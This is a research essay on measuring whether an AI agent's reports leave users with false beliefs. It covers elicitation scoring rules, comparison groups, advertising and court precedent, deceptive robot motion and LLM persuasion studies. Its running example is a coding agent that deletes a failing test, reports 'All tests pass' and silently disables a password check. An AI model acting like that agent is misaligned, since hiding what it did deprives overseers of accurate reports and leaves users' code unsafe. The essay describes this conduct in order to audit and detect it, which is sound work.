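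The bias can hide differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment in which men had been more confident than women of winning a tournament. When participants did not see the numbers, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women did, after adjusting for performance. When participants saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. An investigator comparing people who read an agent's report with people who read an accurate account could miss a real difference in the same way. If every reported belief moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to 0.5, the difference between the group averages shrinks to $1-\alpha$ of its true size.

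Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull to the centre and found that it held up under further checks. Because they reanalysed the original data, their work shows that the analysis is sound but doesn't test whether the effect would recur in new people. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a study to test this by asking people at a conference about the UK National Lottery, but got only 8 of the 140 participants hoped for.

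### Paid and unpaid reports

Details of the payment can make answers worse, so perhaps investigators should simply ask people what they believe. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism with introspection, in which people report a belief without being paid for accuracy. Both paid methods took more time and effort than introspection. The binarized rule also led to systematically larger errors, and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism reduced accuracy by a smaller amount.

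Skill with probabilities helped people under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on a research network's blog, participants who found the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism difficult often tried harder and became more accurate, but this did not happen under the binarized rule. Programmers are probably better with numbers than most online respondents, so the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism may work better for them than it does on average.

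Earlier evidence is less one-sided. In *Experimental methods*, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) reviewed the field and concluded that introspection seems to do about as well as rather complex paid methods. Danz and colleagues, however, cite three studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. Schotter and Trevino describe a study by Armantier and Treich in which reports were less biased but varied more when the payments were hypothetical. In an experiment by Offerman and Sonnemans that required people to study before making predictions, those paid a flat fee worked as hard and predicted as accurately as those paid by the quadratic rule.

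The online comparison used *induced beliefs*, meaning that the researchers gave participants the information that determined the correct probability. Participants in such a study have little reason to lie, so paying them for truthful reports prevents little dishonesty and could easily confuse them. The case for payment is stronger for a programmer who has approved broken code and might be embarrassed to admit it. However, a penalty of one cent for misreporting a belief by ten points is too small to overcome much embarrassment.

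Payment can also fail when people have a stake in the truth of the proposition. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, explains that almost all standard methods, including the binarized rule, assume that the prize is worth the same to a person whether the proposition is true or false. Suppose the programmer will face a costly repair if the bug remains, and would value the prize twice as much in that case. The best report under the binarized rule is then

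$$r = \frac{p}{p + 2(1-p)},$$

so a programmer who believes 0.8 should report 0.67. The report is too low even though the programmer understands the rule perfectly. Tsakas proposes a follow-up choice between two lotteries that reveals whether a report is too high or too low. It requires an action by which the investigator can make the proposition more likely, so it is better suited to predictions than to facts about a finished session. (Payments can cause other problems when people also earn money from the task itself, because they may use one payment to insure against the other.)

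Even when a well-designed rule determines people's pay, the way a question divides up the possibilities can affect the beliefs they report. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) withheld the numbers that had misled the Pittsburgh students and paid everyone by the same rule. Participants judged their chance of ranking first in a group of four. Those asked for the probabilities of ranking first and of not ranking first put their chance of ranking first at 38% on average, compared with 22% among those asked for a probability for each of the four ranks. Since the average chance of ranking first is 25%, the first result suggests that people are overconfident and the second suggests that they are not. Studies of sports bets and of German households' inflation forecasts found the same effect.

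Zihlmann's explanation is that people mix their belief $\theta$ with a default $d$, which gives equal probability to every category in the question:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha d.$$

The default was 50% for the question with two categories and 25% for the question with four. Since the averages differ by 16 points and the defaults by 25, $\alpha$ is about $16/25 = 0.64$. Solving for $\theta$ gives about 17% from either group, which suggests people were underconfident. This correction assumes that the weight on the default is the same in both formats. Investigators could apply it to the deleted test by asking half the programmers whether or not the agent corrected the code, and asking the other half to divide 100% among correcting the code, rewriting the test, removing the test and doing something else.

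For most questions about an AI's conduct, a flat fee and a clear request for an honest answer seem the best starting point. If respondents have a reason to misreport, the investigator can add a payment, tell them truthfully that accuracy gives them the best chance of winning it, and offer the formula to anyone who asks. In the Pittsburgh treatment that used this approach, only one of 60 students asked for the formula.

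Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precision to give a stronger incentive. Suppose the investigator needs to know only whether a programmer's belief that the bug is fixed is above 0.8, the level at which accepting the agent's change becomes worthwhile. The investigator can offer a choice between a bet that wins $8 if the bug is fixed and a ticket that wins $8 with probability 0.8. A programmer who believes 0.7 and chooses the bet lowers their chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Under the binarized rule, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 would lower it by only 1 point. The choice is also easier to understand, although it shows only whether the belief is above or below 0.8.

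### When the investigator does not know the truth

Every payment described so far depends on whether the proposition is true. Investigators can find out whether the bug has been fixed by running the restored test, but they may never learn whether the agent meant to hide it. They can still reward honest answers to such questions by comparing respondents' answers with one another.

The simplest way would be to pay people for giving the most popular answer, but then anyone who expected to be in the minority would have a reason to lie. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed rewarding answers that are more common than respondents collectively predict. Each person answers the question and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. If $\bar x_k$ is the share who give answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares, everyone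 who gives that answer scores

$$\ln \frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}.$$

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

This favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A programmer who suspects the agent of hiding the bug will usually expect more people to share this suspicion than an unsuspicious programmer would. They therefore expect the average prediction of how many people are suspicious to be too low, which would make their own answer more common than predicted. The unsuspicious programmer can reason the same way about the opposite answer. Both therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly, provided that they expect others to be honest too.

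Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Some participants competed for $25 on their truth-serum scores, while others could win $25 at random. The researchers also offered some people in each group ten cents for every item they said they recognised. People competing on score, with or without the ten-cent offer, claimed to recognise fewer invented items than people who had only the random draw, and about as many real ones. They also took longer over the questions (7 minutes 23 seconds compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds).

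Participants had been told that the scoring rewarded honesty and came from an MIT professor who had published it in *Science*, which alone may have made some of them more careful. But in another experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid people by score without explaining the scoring, and people claimed to recognise invented items less often as the survey went on. This suggests that the payments themselves had an effect. The theory is less secure than these results because it assumes many respondents who start from the same beliefs and update them perfectly, and it allows other stable outcomes in which people do not tell the truth.

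A high score shows that an answer was surprisingly common, not that it was true. Suppose 100 programmers read that all tests pass, and 99 of them say that the bug is fixed. One noticed the deletion and says that it is not. If everyone had predicted that 80% would say "fixed" and 20% "not fixed", the scores are

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.80} \approx 0.21 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.01}{0.20} \approx -3.0.$$

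The 99 misled programmers score well because the agent's report convinced more people than they expected. The only programmer who is right gets by far the worst score. The correct answer would have scored higher if 10 programmers had noticed the deletion and everyone had predicted that only 3% would say "not fixed". That answer would then score about 1.2, and "fixed" about −0.07. The ranking depends on how people's answers compare with their predictions, so an investigator cannot tell from the scores alone whether the higher-scoring answer is true.

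*Peer prediction* has the same limitation. The investigator uses one person's answer to forecast another's, and pays the first person according to how good the forecast is. This requires knowing in advance how the answers are related. Suppose a second programmer thinks the bug is fixed with probability 0.8 when the first thinks it is, and with probability 0.4 when the first thinks it isn't. If the first says "fixed", the investigator forecasts with probability 0.8 that the second will also say "fixed". If the first says "not fixed", that probability is 0.4. The investigator scores the forecast by the quadratic rule.

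Because the quadratic rule is proper, the first programmer expects the highest score when the investigator enters the forecast that matches the programmer's actual belief. Assuming the second programmer is honest, someone who believes the bug is fixed expects 0.84 from saying so and 0.68 from denying it, while someone who believes it is not fixed expects 0.76 from saying so and 0.60 from claiming that it is.

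Now suppose the agent's report has misled both of them. Both say "fixed", and each earns $1-(1-0.8)^2 = 0.96$, the same as if the bug had been fixed or if they had agreed to say "fixed" without reading the report. When one message misleads everyone who reads it, their agreement indicates how persuasive the message was.

Comparing respondents can therefore encourage people to say what they think the agent was trying to do, but the investigator still needs independent evidence to count any answer as false. If the questionnaire also contains propositions with known answers, the investigator can more simply tell respondents that payment will depend on one question chosen from those with answers that can be checked, without saying which these are. Respondents who cannot tell which questions qualify then have a reason to answer all of them carefully.

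## Tracing a false belief to the AI's act with comparison groups

Suppose an investigator shows the agent's report to a sample of programmers, and 62% of them say the bug has been fixed. All of these answers are false, but the report may not have caused all of them. Some programmers trust coding agents and would have assumed the bug was fixed without reading the report. Others may have guessed, or thought the question was whether the agent had finished its work.

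To find out whether the AI's act caused a false belief, the investigator can use a *comparison group*, made up of people who answer the same questions after seeing an accurate account, or nothing, in place of the AI's act. This works better than telling people to answer only from what they have just read, or asking them where their belief came from. Diamond and colleagues warn that such instructions probably work only in part, because people often can't identify the source of their impressions. Some answers have no source at all, as when people in Weaver and Prelec's surveys claimed to recognise invented items.

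### The net false-belief rate

Suppose the investigator randomly divides the programmers into two groups. One reads the agent's report, "All tests pass." The other reads an accurate report, "I deleted the failing test. The remaining tests pass." In the first group, 62% say the bug has been fixed, and 22% of the second group still say so, perhaps because they skimmed the report or assumed the test was out of date. The *net false-belief rate* is the share who hold the false belief after seeing the AI's act, minus the share who hold it in the comparison group. Here it is 62 − 22 = 40 percentage points.

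To see what this number measures, let $Y_i(1)$ be 1 if programmer $i$ would hold the false belief after reading the agent's report, and 0 otherwise. Let $Y_i(0)$ be the same for the accurate report. The investigator sees only one of these for each person, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the difference between the shares estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)] = P\big(Y_i(1)=1,\,Y_i(0)=0\big) - P\big(Y_i(1)=0,\,Y_i(0)=1\big).$$

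The first probability is the share of programmers who are wrong after the agent's report but would have been right after the accurate one. The second is the share for whom the reverse is true, perhaps because they would take the deletion as a sign that the test was faulty and the code was fine. If there are no such programmers, the agent's report induced the false belief in exactly 40% of programmers. Otherwise, the figure is more than 40% and at most 62%. The net rate is therefore a minimum, apart from sampling error. Of every 62 programmers who hold the false belief, at least 40 hold it because of the report, although the investigator can't tell which ones.

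Subtracting the comparison group's rate also removes some measurement errors. If the wording of a question adds 5 points to the false answers in both groups, the difference stays the same. But people with less information guess more. If the comparison group had read nothing about the session and half of them guessed that the bug was fixed, the net rate would be only 12 points (62% minus 50%), even if everyone who gave the false answer after reading the report was sure of it. Recording "don't know" separately reduces this problem.

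Subtracting the comparison group's rate of false belief does not remove beliefs that people form from the report only when asked. A programmer may read "all tests pass" without thinking about the bug, then conclude that it is fixed when a question mentions it. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, found that people who were not very involved with an advertisement may infer its implied claim only when their beliefs are measured, which makes the advertisement appear to have deceived them earlier. The comparison group has no misleading report to draw such inferences from, so these late inferences remain in the net rate.

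### What the comparison group sees

An investigator can show the comparison group nothing, a neutral account such as "The agent has finished working on the task," or an accurate account. The table gives invented results for two false beliefs. After the agent's report, 62% of people believe that the bug has been fixed, and 95% believe that the check for saved passwords is still on.

| The comparison group sees | Causal question | Net rate for the bug | Net rate for the password check |
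|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the session | Did the report make the false belief more common than it would have been anyway? | 62 − 45 = 17 | 95 − 95 = 0 |
| A neutral account | Did the report's content have an effect beyond the news that the agent had finished? | 62 − 50 = 12 | 95 − 95 = 0 |
| An accurate account | How much false belief would an accurate report have prevented? | 62 − 22 = 40 | 95 − 5 = 90 |

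The choice of comparison group can greatly affect the result, as in the password check example. Before the session, programmers correctly believed that the check was on. The agent made this belief false by turning the check off, and its report gave them no reason to reconsider. People who saw nothing hold the same false belief equally often, so a comparison with them gives a net rate of zero. An investigator who relied on it would conclude that the agent had misled nobody.

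An accurate account is therefore the best thing to show the comparison group in most audits of an agent, especially where omissions are a concern. This comparison also counts misconceptions against the agent when it left them in place rather than created them. That seems fair when the agent caused the facts to change, but less fair when the misconception is about something the agent had no reason to mention. If the question is whether users would be better off with no report at all, the comparison group should see nothing.

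### Asking the same people twice

Costello et al. and Shen et al. measured beliefs before and after a conversation with a model. This design needs fewer people because each person's first answer serves as the baseline, and researchers can see whose belief changed. But the baseline is what people believed before the AI's act, so the comparison is similar to one with people who saw nothing, and it would miss the password check for the same reason. The first round of questions can also alert people to what the study is about. Separate groups avoid this and allow a comparison with an accurate account, but they require a larger sample.

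Comparing separate groups supports a causal claim only if people are assigned to them at random. In a case about Doan's, a back pain remedy, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1999) considered a survey of 400 people who used Doan's and 400 who had heard of it but did not use it. An expert compared their beliefs with those of users and non-users of other painkillers, to account for the effect of using a product. This is better than no comparison, but people choose their own painkillers, and some may have chosen Doan's because they already thought it worked better. The same problem would arise if an investigator compared programmers who use a coding agent with programmers who avoid it.

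### Ten magazine advertisements

Advertising researchers developed these methods decades before anyone needed them for AI. An advertisement, like an agent's report, can be true and still leave people with a false belief. In 1975, Jacob Jacoby and Constance Small proposed comparing an advertisement with a corrected version of itself. *Identifying Misleading Advertising* (Russo, Metcalf and Stephens, 1981) credits them with this idea and tests it. The paper also rejects a common view, which it attributes to Jacoby and Small among others, that an advertisement is misleading if more than a fixed percentage of consumers hold the false belief. Even a very high percentage might consist of people who already believed it. Using a fixed percentage also confuses whether an advertisement misleads with how much harm it does.

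Russo and colleagues chose ten magazine advertisements with claims that conflicted with the facts, and prepared versions that corrected only those claims. One advertisement listed a Dole banana as having 85 calories, and the corrected version gave the true figure for a medium-sized banana, 101. The corrections were visibly typed, so the researchers also retyped parts of the originals to make the two versions look equally altered. They analysed responses from 82 members of parents', church and women's organisations around Chicago. Each person saw some advertisements in the original version, some in the corrected version and some not at all.

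The researchers counted only errors that helped the advertiser, such as believing that a banana has fewer than 100 calories. They reasoned that advertisers have an incentive to correct the opposite error themselves. The table shows the share of people who made these errors for six of the ten products.

| Product and false belief | Original | No advertisement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dole bananas: too few calories | 92% | 44% | 20% |
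| Chevrolet Nova: too low a price for the car pictured | 65% | 0% | 16% |
| Carlton cigarettes: too much tar in the closest rival | 92% | 94% | 40% |
| Diet Imperial margarine: suitable for cooking | 100% | 85% | 24% |
| Granola bars: too nutritious | 82% | 87% | 56% |
| Kellogg's cereal: a nutritional claim | 88% | 60% | 92% |

Only the banana and car advertisements produced significantly more false belief than no advertisement. Russo and colleagues call this *incremental misleadingness*. Of the 26 people who saw the original banana advertisement, 13 gave the exact figure of 85 calories, compared with 1 of the 36 who saw no advertisement, which also suggests that the advertisement caused the belief. An investigator can look for similar evidence that a false belief came from an agent's report. If the agent writes that 212 tests pass when the number is 211, anyone who repeats 212 probably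 got it from the report.

The advertisements for Carlton, Diet Imperial, the granola bars and the breakfast drink Tang did not significantly increase false beliefs, but people who saw corrected versions held fewer of them. Russo and colleagues call this *exploitive misleadingness*, because the advertiser benefits from an existing misconception. Diet Imperial margarine was half water and so unsuitable for baking, but most people assumed they could bake with it even without seeing an advertisement. Adding "Do not use in baking" reduced the false belief from 100% to 24%. The password check follows the same pattern.

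A correction can also make people doubt claims that are true. To check for this, the researchers asked about an important true claim in each advertisement. On average, 73% of answers were correct after either version, compared with 44% after no advertisement, so the corrections had not weakened the advertisements' legitimate message. In the deleted-test example, both groups can be asked whether the remaining tests pass, which both reports correctly state. If readers of the accurate report are less likely than the other group to believe this too, the report has made them suspicious in general, and some of the 40 points may reflect that suspicion.

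The researchers made two kinds of correction. For Carlton, they replaced a selective list of rival brands with the brands lowest in tar. For the granola bars, they only removed the word "wholesome". They expected the second kind to have a smaller effect, since leaving out a claim does less to correct a misconception than stating the truth. Likewise, an investigator who only deletes "all tests pass" from the agent's report has written a report that is closer to neutral than accurate.

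The samples were small: between 15 and 46 people saw each version of each advertisement. The Kellogg's advertisement raised false belief by 28 points, but the result was not statistically significant. Russo and colleagues list the granola reduction from 82% to 56% as significant at the 5% level, but a standard two-sided test on groups of 17 and 16 people gives a p-value of about 0.10. The strongest results, such as those for bananas and margarine, are not so close to the significance threshold.

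### Regulators and courts

In a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) defined deception as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not need to show that anyone formed a false belief. It sets no minimum percentage, but misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough. The definition excludes eccentric misreadings, so a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few people think that it all comes from Denmark. Preston, who had often advised the FTC on advertising, described a challenge in the 1980s to its practice of acting when an advertisement deceived only a minority.

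The FTC can usually establish the meaning of an advertiser's explicit claim from the words. For implied claims and omissions, it sometimes needs outside evidence, such as a survey. One complaint alleged that buyers of crafts sold in Alaska would wrongly assume native Alaskans had made them by hand. The FTC dismissed it because its own lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed this. Andrews and Maronick (1995) report that outside evidence often carries substantial weight in cases about implied claims, though the FTC does not strictly require it.

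Companies can sue rivals under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising. Experts' surveys in these cases now usually include a control group, which sees the same advertisement without the disputed material. In an example from Diamond and colleagues, 40% of people believe a deceptive claim after seeing a commercial and 8% believe it after seeing the control version, so the expert can attribute the 32-point difference to the claim. In a 2009 trademark dispute between CytoSport and Vital Pharmaceuticals, 51.9% of the test group and 26.5% of the control group were confused, so the net figure was 25.4 percentage points, about half the raw one.

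Diamond and colleagues cite several courts that excluded or discounted surveys because they had no control group. In 2022, one judge wrote that "without a control group it is impossible to establish cause and effect." A poor control can also make a survey less credible. When the Indianapolis Colts tried to stop a new football team from using the name "Baltimore Colts", the court noted that the survey's control name, "Baltimore Horses", was less attractive for a team. The results could therefore reflect the appeal of the names as well as the confusion they caused. Similarly, an accurate report would be a poor control for the agent's report if it were three times as long and had a red warning at the top.

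These cases do not give investigators a percentage to use as a threshold for AI. A court's confidence in a figure depends on how the expert obtained it. In a dispute about a Tropicana orange juice advertisement, an expert interpreted people's open-ended answers and concluded that 43% thought the advertisement portrayed the juice as freshly squeezed. The judge read the same answers and counted no more than 15%.

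A court has dismissed an even larger figure because the survey question was leading. In *Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Company v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1994), Johnson & Johnson-Merck, an antacid maker, complained about commercials that called a competing Maalox product the "strongest". Its survey asked people what the commercials said the product was "strongest at doing", and about 90% answered, in substance, that it was strongest at giving relief. The dissent argued that the survey was striking evidence that the commercials had misled people.

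It is hard to predict which questions judges will consider leading. According to Diamond and colleagues, one court accepted a question about whether a painkiller contained more, the same amount or less pain reliever than the respondent's usual brand. Another court rejected a question about whether two painkillers were equally likely to cause ulcers, mainly because the answer options implied that the commercial had addressed ulcers. "How did the agent fix the bug?" would be leading in the same way, because it implies that the agent fixed the bug.

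A control group can show how much of a result comes from the question, since both groups answer it. If 90% of people who read the agent's report describe a fix, but so do 85% of those who read the accurate report, the net rate is only 5 points. But a control group can't correct for a question this leading. When 85% of the control group gives the false answer, the net rate can't exceed 15 points, however misleading the agent's report is.

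Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment With Consumer Survey Evidence* (2011) describes a ruling that a court need not consider a survey if the label as a whole could not mislead a reasonable consumer. That rule makes sense for deciding whether a company should be liable, but someone overseeing an AI system still has a reason to ask users what they believe, because a user who misunderstands a clear report can't properly supervise the agent. The 22% of programmers who were wrong after reading the accurate report also need help, in their case a clearer report.

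### Respondents who try to please the investigator

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but what they read can give them different ideas about the study. An *experimenter demand effect* is a change in people's behaviour that comes from their beliefs about what the researcher wants. For example, programmers who read a suspiciously brief report may guess that the study is about deceptive agents and say that the bug is not fixed, to be helpful. Readers of the accurate report have less reason to suspect this. Let $N$ be the true net rate, and let $d_1$ and $d_0$ be the changes that demand causes in the report group and the comparison group. The investigator then observes

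$$N + (d_1 - d_0).$$

Demand effects cancel if they are equal in both groups. But if demand lowers the share in the report group by 6 points and has no effect on the other group, a true net rate of 46 points appears as 40.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) propose creating demand deliberately, in both directions, to find out how much difference it could make. The investigator tells some people in each group that the researchers expect readers of these instructions to be more likely than usual to say that the bug is fixed, and tells others that the researchers expect the opposite. Let $s_1^+$ and $s_1^-$ be the shares of the report group who give the false answer after each message, and $s_0^+$ and $s_0^-$ the same shares in the comparison group. The bounds are

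$$s_1^- - s_0^+ \;\le\; N \;\le\; s_1^+ - s_0^-.$$

If the shares are 65% and 58% in the report group and 25% and 20% in the comparison group, the true net rate is between 33 percentage points (58 − 25) and 45 percentage points (65 − 20).

The method assumes that people, on average, go along with what they think the researcher wants, and that the deliberate message is at least as informative as any hint they picked up from the study itself. De Quidt and colleagues tested the first assumption by having people make the same choice twice, the second time with an explicit request to do more or less. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% did the opposite. Nobody can test the second assumption directly, because it concerns what people would have done without any hint.

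De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, in experiments with about 19,000 people. When the researchers only stated what they expected, responses to the two messages differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When they told people "You will do us a favor" by choosing more or less, the difference averaged 0.6. For a yes-or-no question to which 62% say yes, these differences are about 6 and 29 percentage points. If both groups responded this strongly, the 40-point net rate would have bounds of about 34 and 46 points with the weaker message and about 13 and 67 with the stronger one, so both ranges would exclude zero.

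De Quidt and colleagues consider the weaker message sufficient for most studies because an explicit statement usually reveals more about the study's aim than the design does. An audit of AI deception may be an exception, since many people already have strong suspicions about what such a study hopes to find. Paying for accuracy may not solve the problem either. In the tasks where de Quidt and colleagues compared real with hypothetical payments, people responded to the messages about equally under both. However, none of the 11 tasks asked people whether a factual statement was true, so these figures are only a rough guide to how far programmers would change their answers about a bug.

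## Experiments that asked people about an AI's conduct

Researchers can study induced false beliefs in a simple way with a robot arm that reaches for one of two bottles. The program fixes which bottle the robot will take, so the researchers know the truth and can stop a video halfway to ask observers to guess. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa designed movements that hide the robot's goal. They expanded the work to seven studies in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015).

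### Movements that hide a goal

The method starts from an observer model. Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so people will think a goal unlikely if the movement so far would be a long detour on the way to it. Let $C$ be the cost of moving from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$, and $V_G(Q)$ the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to the goal $G$. The observer is then assumed to give $G$ the probability

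$$P(G) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(-[\,C + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\,]\big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expression in square brackets is the size of the detour. If the movement so far is no detour for the left bottle and a detour of 2 for the right one, the observer should give the left bottle a probability of about 0.88. A robot that wants the right bottle can therefore mislead people by swinging out to the left and turning late. The program searches for the path that keeps the predicted probability of the real goal as low as possible along the way.

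An agent can mislead people by taking a detour only if they expect it to move efficiently. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) uses a similar model with a parameter for how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. An observer who expects nearly random movement learns nothing from a detour, so the agent cannot mislead them and its best policy is to take the shortest route.

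Dragan and colleagues tested the movements on 234 online participants, using videos of a disc moving towards one of two goals. Each person saw one path, stopped at one of three points, then named the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The comparison group saw the disc move straight to its goal, which misled very few people. The program's path, one drawn by an animator and one drawn by an amateur all misled significantly more. Of these three, people recognized the real goal of the program's path earliest, and when the video stopped near the end, 65% of its viewers named the right goal.

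The observer model was only partly right about people. In a further study with 313 participants, one path ran exactly between the two goals for as long as possible. The model predicted that observers would be undecided, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one goal or the other. The share of correct answers could not have revealed this overconfidence. If half the observers are certain of the left goal and half are certain of the right, 50% are correct, the same as if everyone had guessed, so it took the confidence question to distinguish the two cases. The simulated characters that Slater and colleagues used could not have been overconfident in this way, because they never jumped to conclusions.

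Asking for a second guess can also change the result. Savas and colleagues compared their own method with the earlier one by Dragan and colleagues on a map with four possible goals, using 240 participants across three methods. The two methods produced wrong first guesses about equally often. When asked for the second most likely goal, people who saw the older method's path often named the right one, while those who saw the new method's path usually got both guesses wrong. People whose second guess is right are less thoroughly misled, and asking for a probability for every goal would measure this directly. In an earlier study, with 320 people and two possible goals, the new method produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as the older method.

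People can also misread an honest agent's movements, especially if they expect deception. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), 69 participants each saw 38 partial paths on maps with three or five possible destinations, and were warned that the agent might be hiding where it was going. After a quarter of the path, they guessed the destination little better than chance, even when the agent was taking the best route. The study measured deceptiveness as the probability participants gave to the most likely false destination minus the probability they gave to the real one. By this measure, honest agents were deceptive early on, which the researchers attribute to the warning.

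Guessing could produce the same result. Someone who puts all their confidence in one of three destinations at random scores +1 two-thirds of the time and −1 otherwise, averaging about +0.33 even though nobody has deceived them. Only the difference between the deceptive and honest agents' scores is evidence of deception.

Observers also learn to recognise deception when they are told the truth afterwards. Dragan and colleagues had 51 people guess a robot's goal from its path in six rounds and showed them the answer after each. A path that exaggerated towards the wrong goal fooled everyone in the first round but had lost much of its effect by the sixth. A robot that mixed misleading paths with honest ones kept fooling people for longer. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) similarly found that varying the paths helped to keep them deceptive. If an investigator shows the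 same programmers many reports and tells them the truth after each, those programmers will soon be harder to fool than ordinary users.

### Whether people see an intention

Dragan and colleagues also asked people whether the robot had meant to mislead them. Twelve participants played a game in which they had to work out which bottle the robot was reaching for and grab it first. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds, then used a deceptive movement. Seven people thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three gave a mechanical reason for it, such as that the arm had to stretch. People's trust in the robot fell on average, though their rating of it as an opponent rose.

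With 12 people, the seven-to-five split is very imprecise. But they all saw the same kind of movement, which a program had chosen to mislead them, so their disagreement came from their own ideas about how robots work. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) asked people about agents that learn by trial and error, and found that observers projected goals onto the agents that might not match their actual ones. People's answers about an AI's aims help reveal what they believe about it, but are weak evidence of the aims themselves.

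### Programmers who do not know their own code

Users can also understand an AI's work poorly when nobody has tried to deceive them. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half worked with a coding agent that edited their files, displayed each change for approval and summarised what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic examples of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both systems used GPT-4.1.

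Students did not know they would later answer 12 questions about their own code. Six tested recall, such as which of two equivalent pieces of code was in their files. The other six tested reasoning, such as what the website would do if a given line changed. Students could see only the snippets included in the questions. A language model wrote the wrong options, so the researchers checked whether these were easy to spot. Two students who had not seen the code got 38% right on questions where guessing would have given 50%.

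Students with the agent finished sooner and built more accurate websites, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions (p < 0.002). Everyone then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better at this, but it had started with better code. After adjustment for the accuracy of the first website, it did worse.

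The agent hid nothing from these students, who could have read every change it made. Those who approved changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, and those who accepted changes by typing their next request averaged 62%. The groups had only seven and six people, and the first group also tended to know more about web development beforehand. The first group still scored below the chatbot group's average.

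A student who can't say which functions are in their files lacks a true belief but doesn't necessarily hold a false one. A multiple-choice question can make the two look alike. The distinction affects which comparison group an audit should use. Suppose an agent turns off the check for saved passwords and doesn't report it, and 60% of its users wrongly say the check is on. Suppose also that 20% of programmers who did the same work by hand make this mistake, as do 35% of users of an agent that reports the change.

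The first agent's users had a net false-belief rate of 40 percentage points when compared with the programmers who worked by hand. Of those points, 15 come from leaving the work to any agent, even an honest one, and 25 come from the omission. This is another reason to compare an agent's report with an accurate report of the same work. The 15 points are worth recording separately, because people who don't know their own code are less able to supervise an agent that edits it.

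### False beliefs about the world, and their correction

Other experiments have used AI systems that researchers set up to mislead people. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 11,780 judgements of news headlines from 589 people. Some participants saw only an AI's wrong verdict on whether a headline was true, while others also saw a deceptive explanation for it. The explanations significantly increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones, compared with the verdict alone.

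The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues went further by letting the model adapt its case to each person. The four experiments had 3,996 participants in total and included the one described earlier, in which the model had to be truthful. In the others, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. They accepted only people whose initial belief in their chosen theory was between 25 and 75 on the scale from 0 to 100. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects.

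Among more recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. No group had a neutral conversation, so the researchers relied on earlier studies in which people who talked to an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. Belief also moved in opposite directions in the two randomly assigned groups, which shows that the argument itself had an effect.

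These experiments are harder to justify than a game with bottles, because participants might leave with a false belief about a real event. Costello and colleagues warned people in the consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate, and did not hide that participants were talking to an AI. MIT's ethics committee classed the studies as exempt. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then went through a two-step correction. First they read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Afterwards they rated their belief a third time.

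On average, the correction reduced belief to below its starting level. After the version without safeguards had argued for a theory, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it started. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 during the conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

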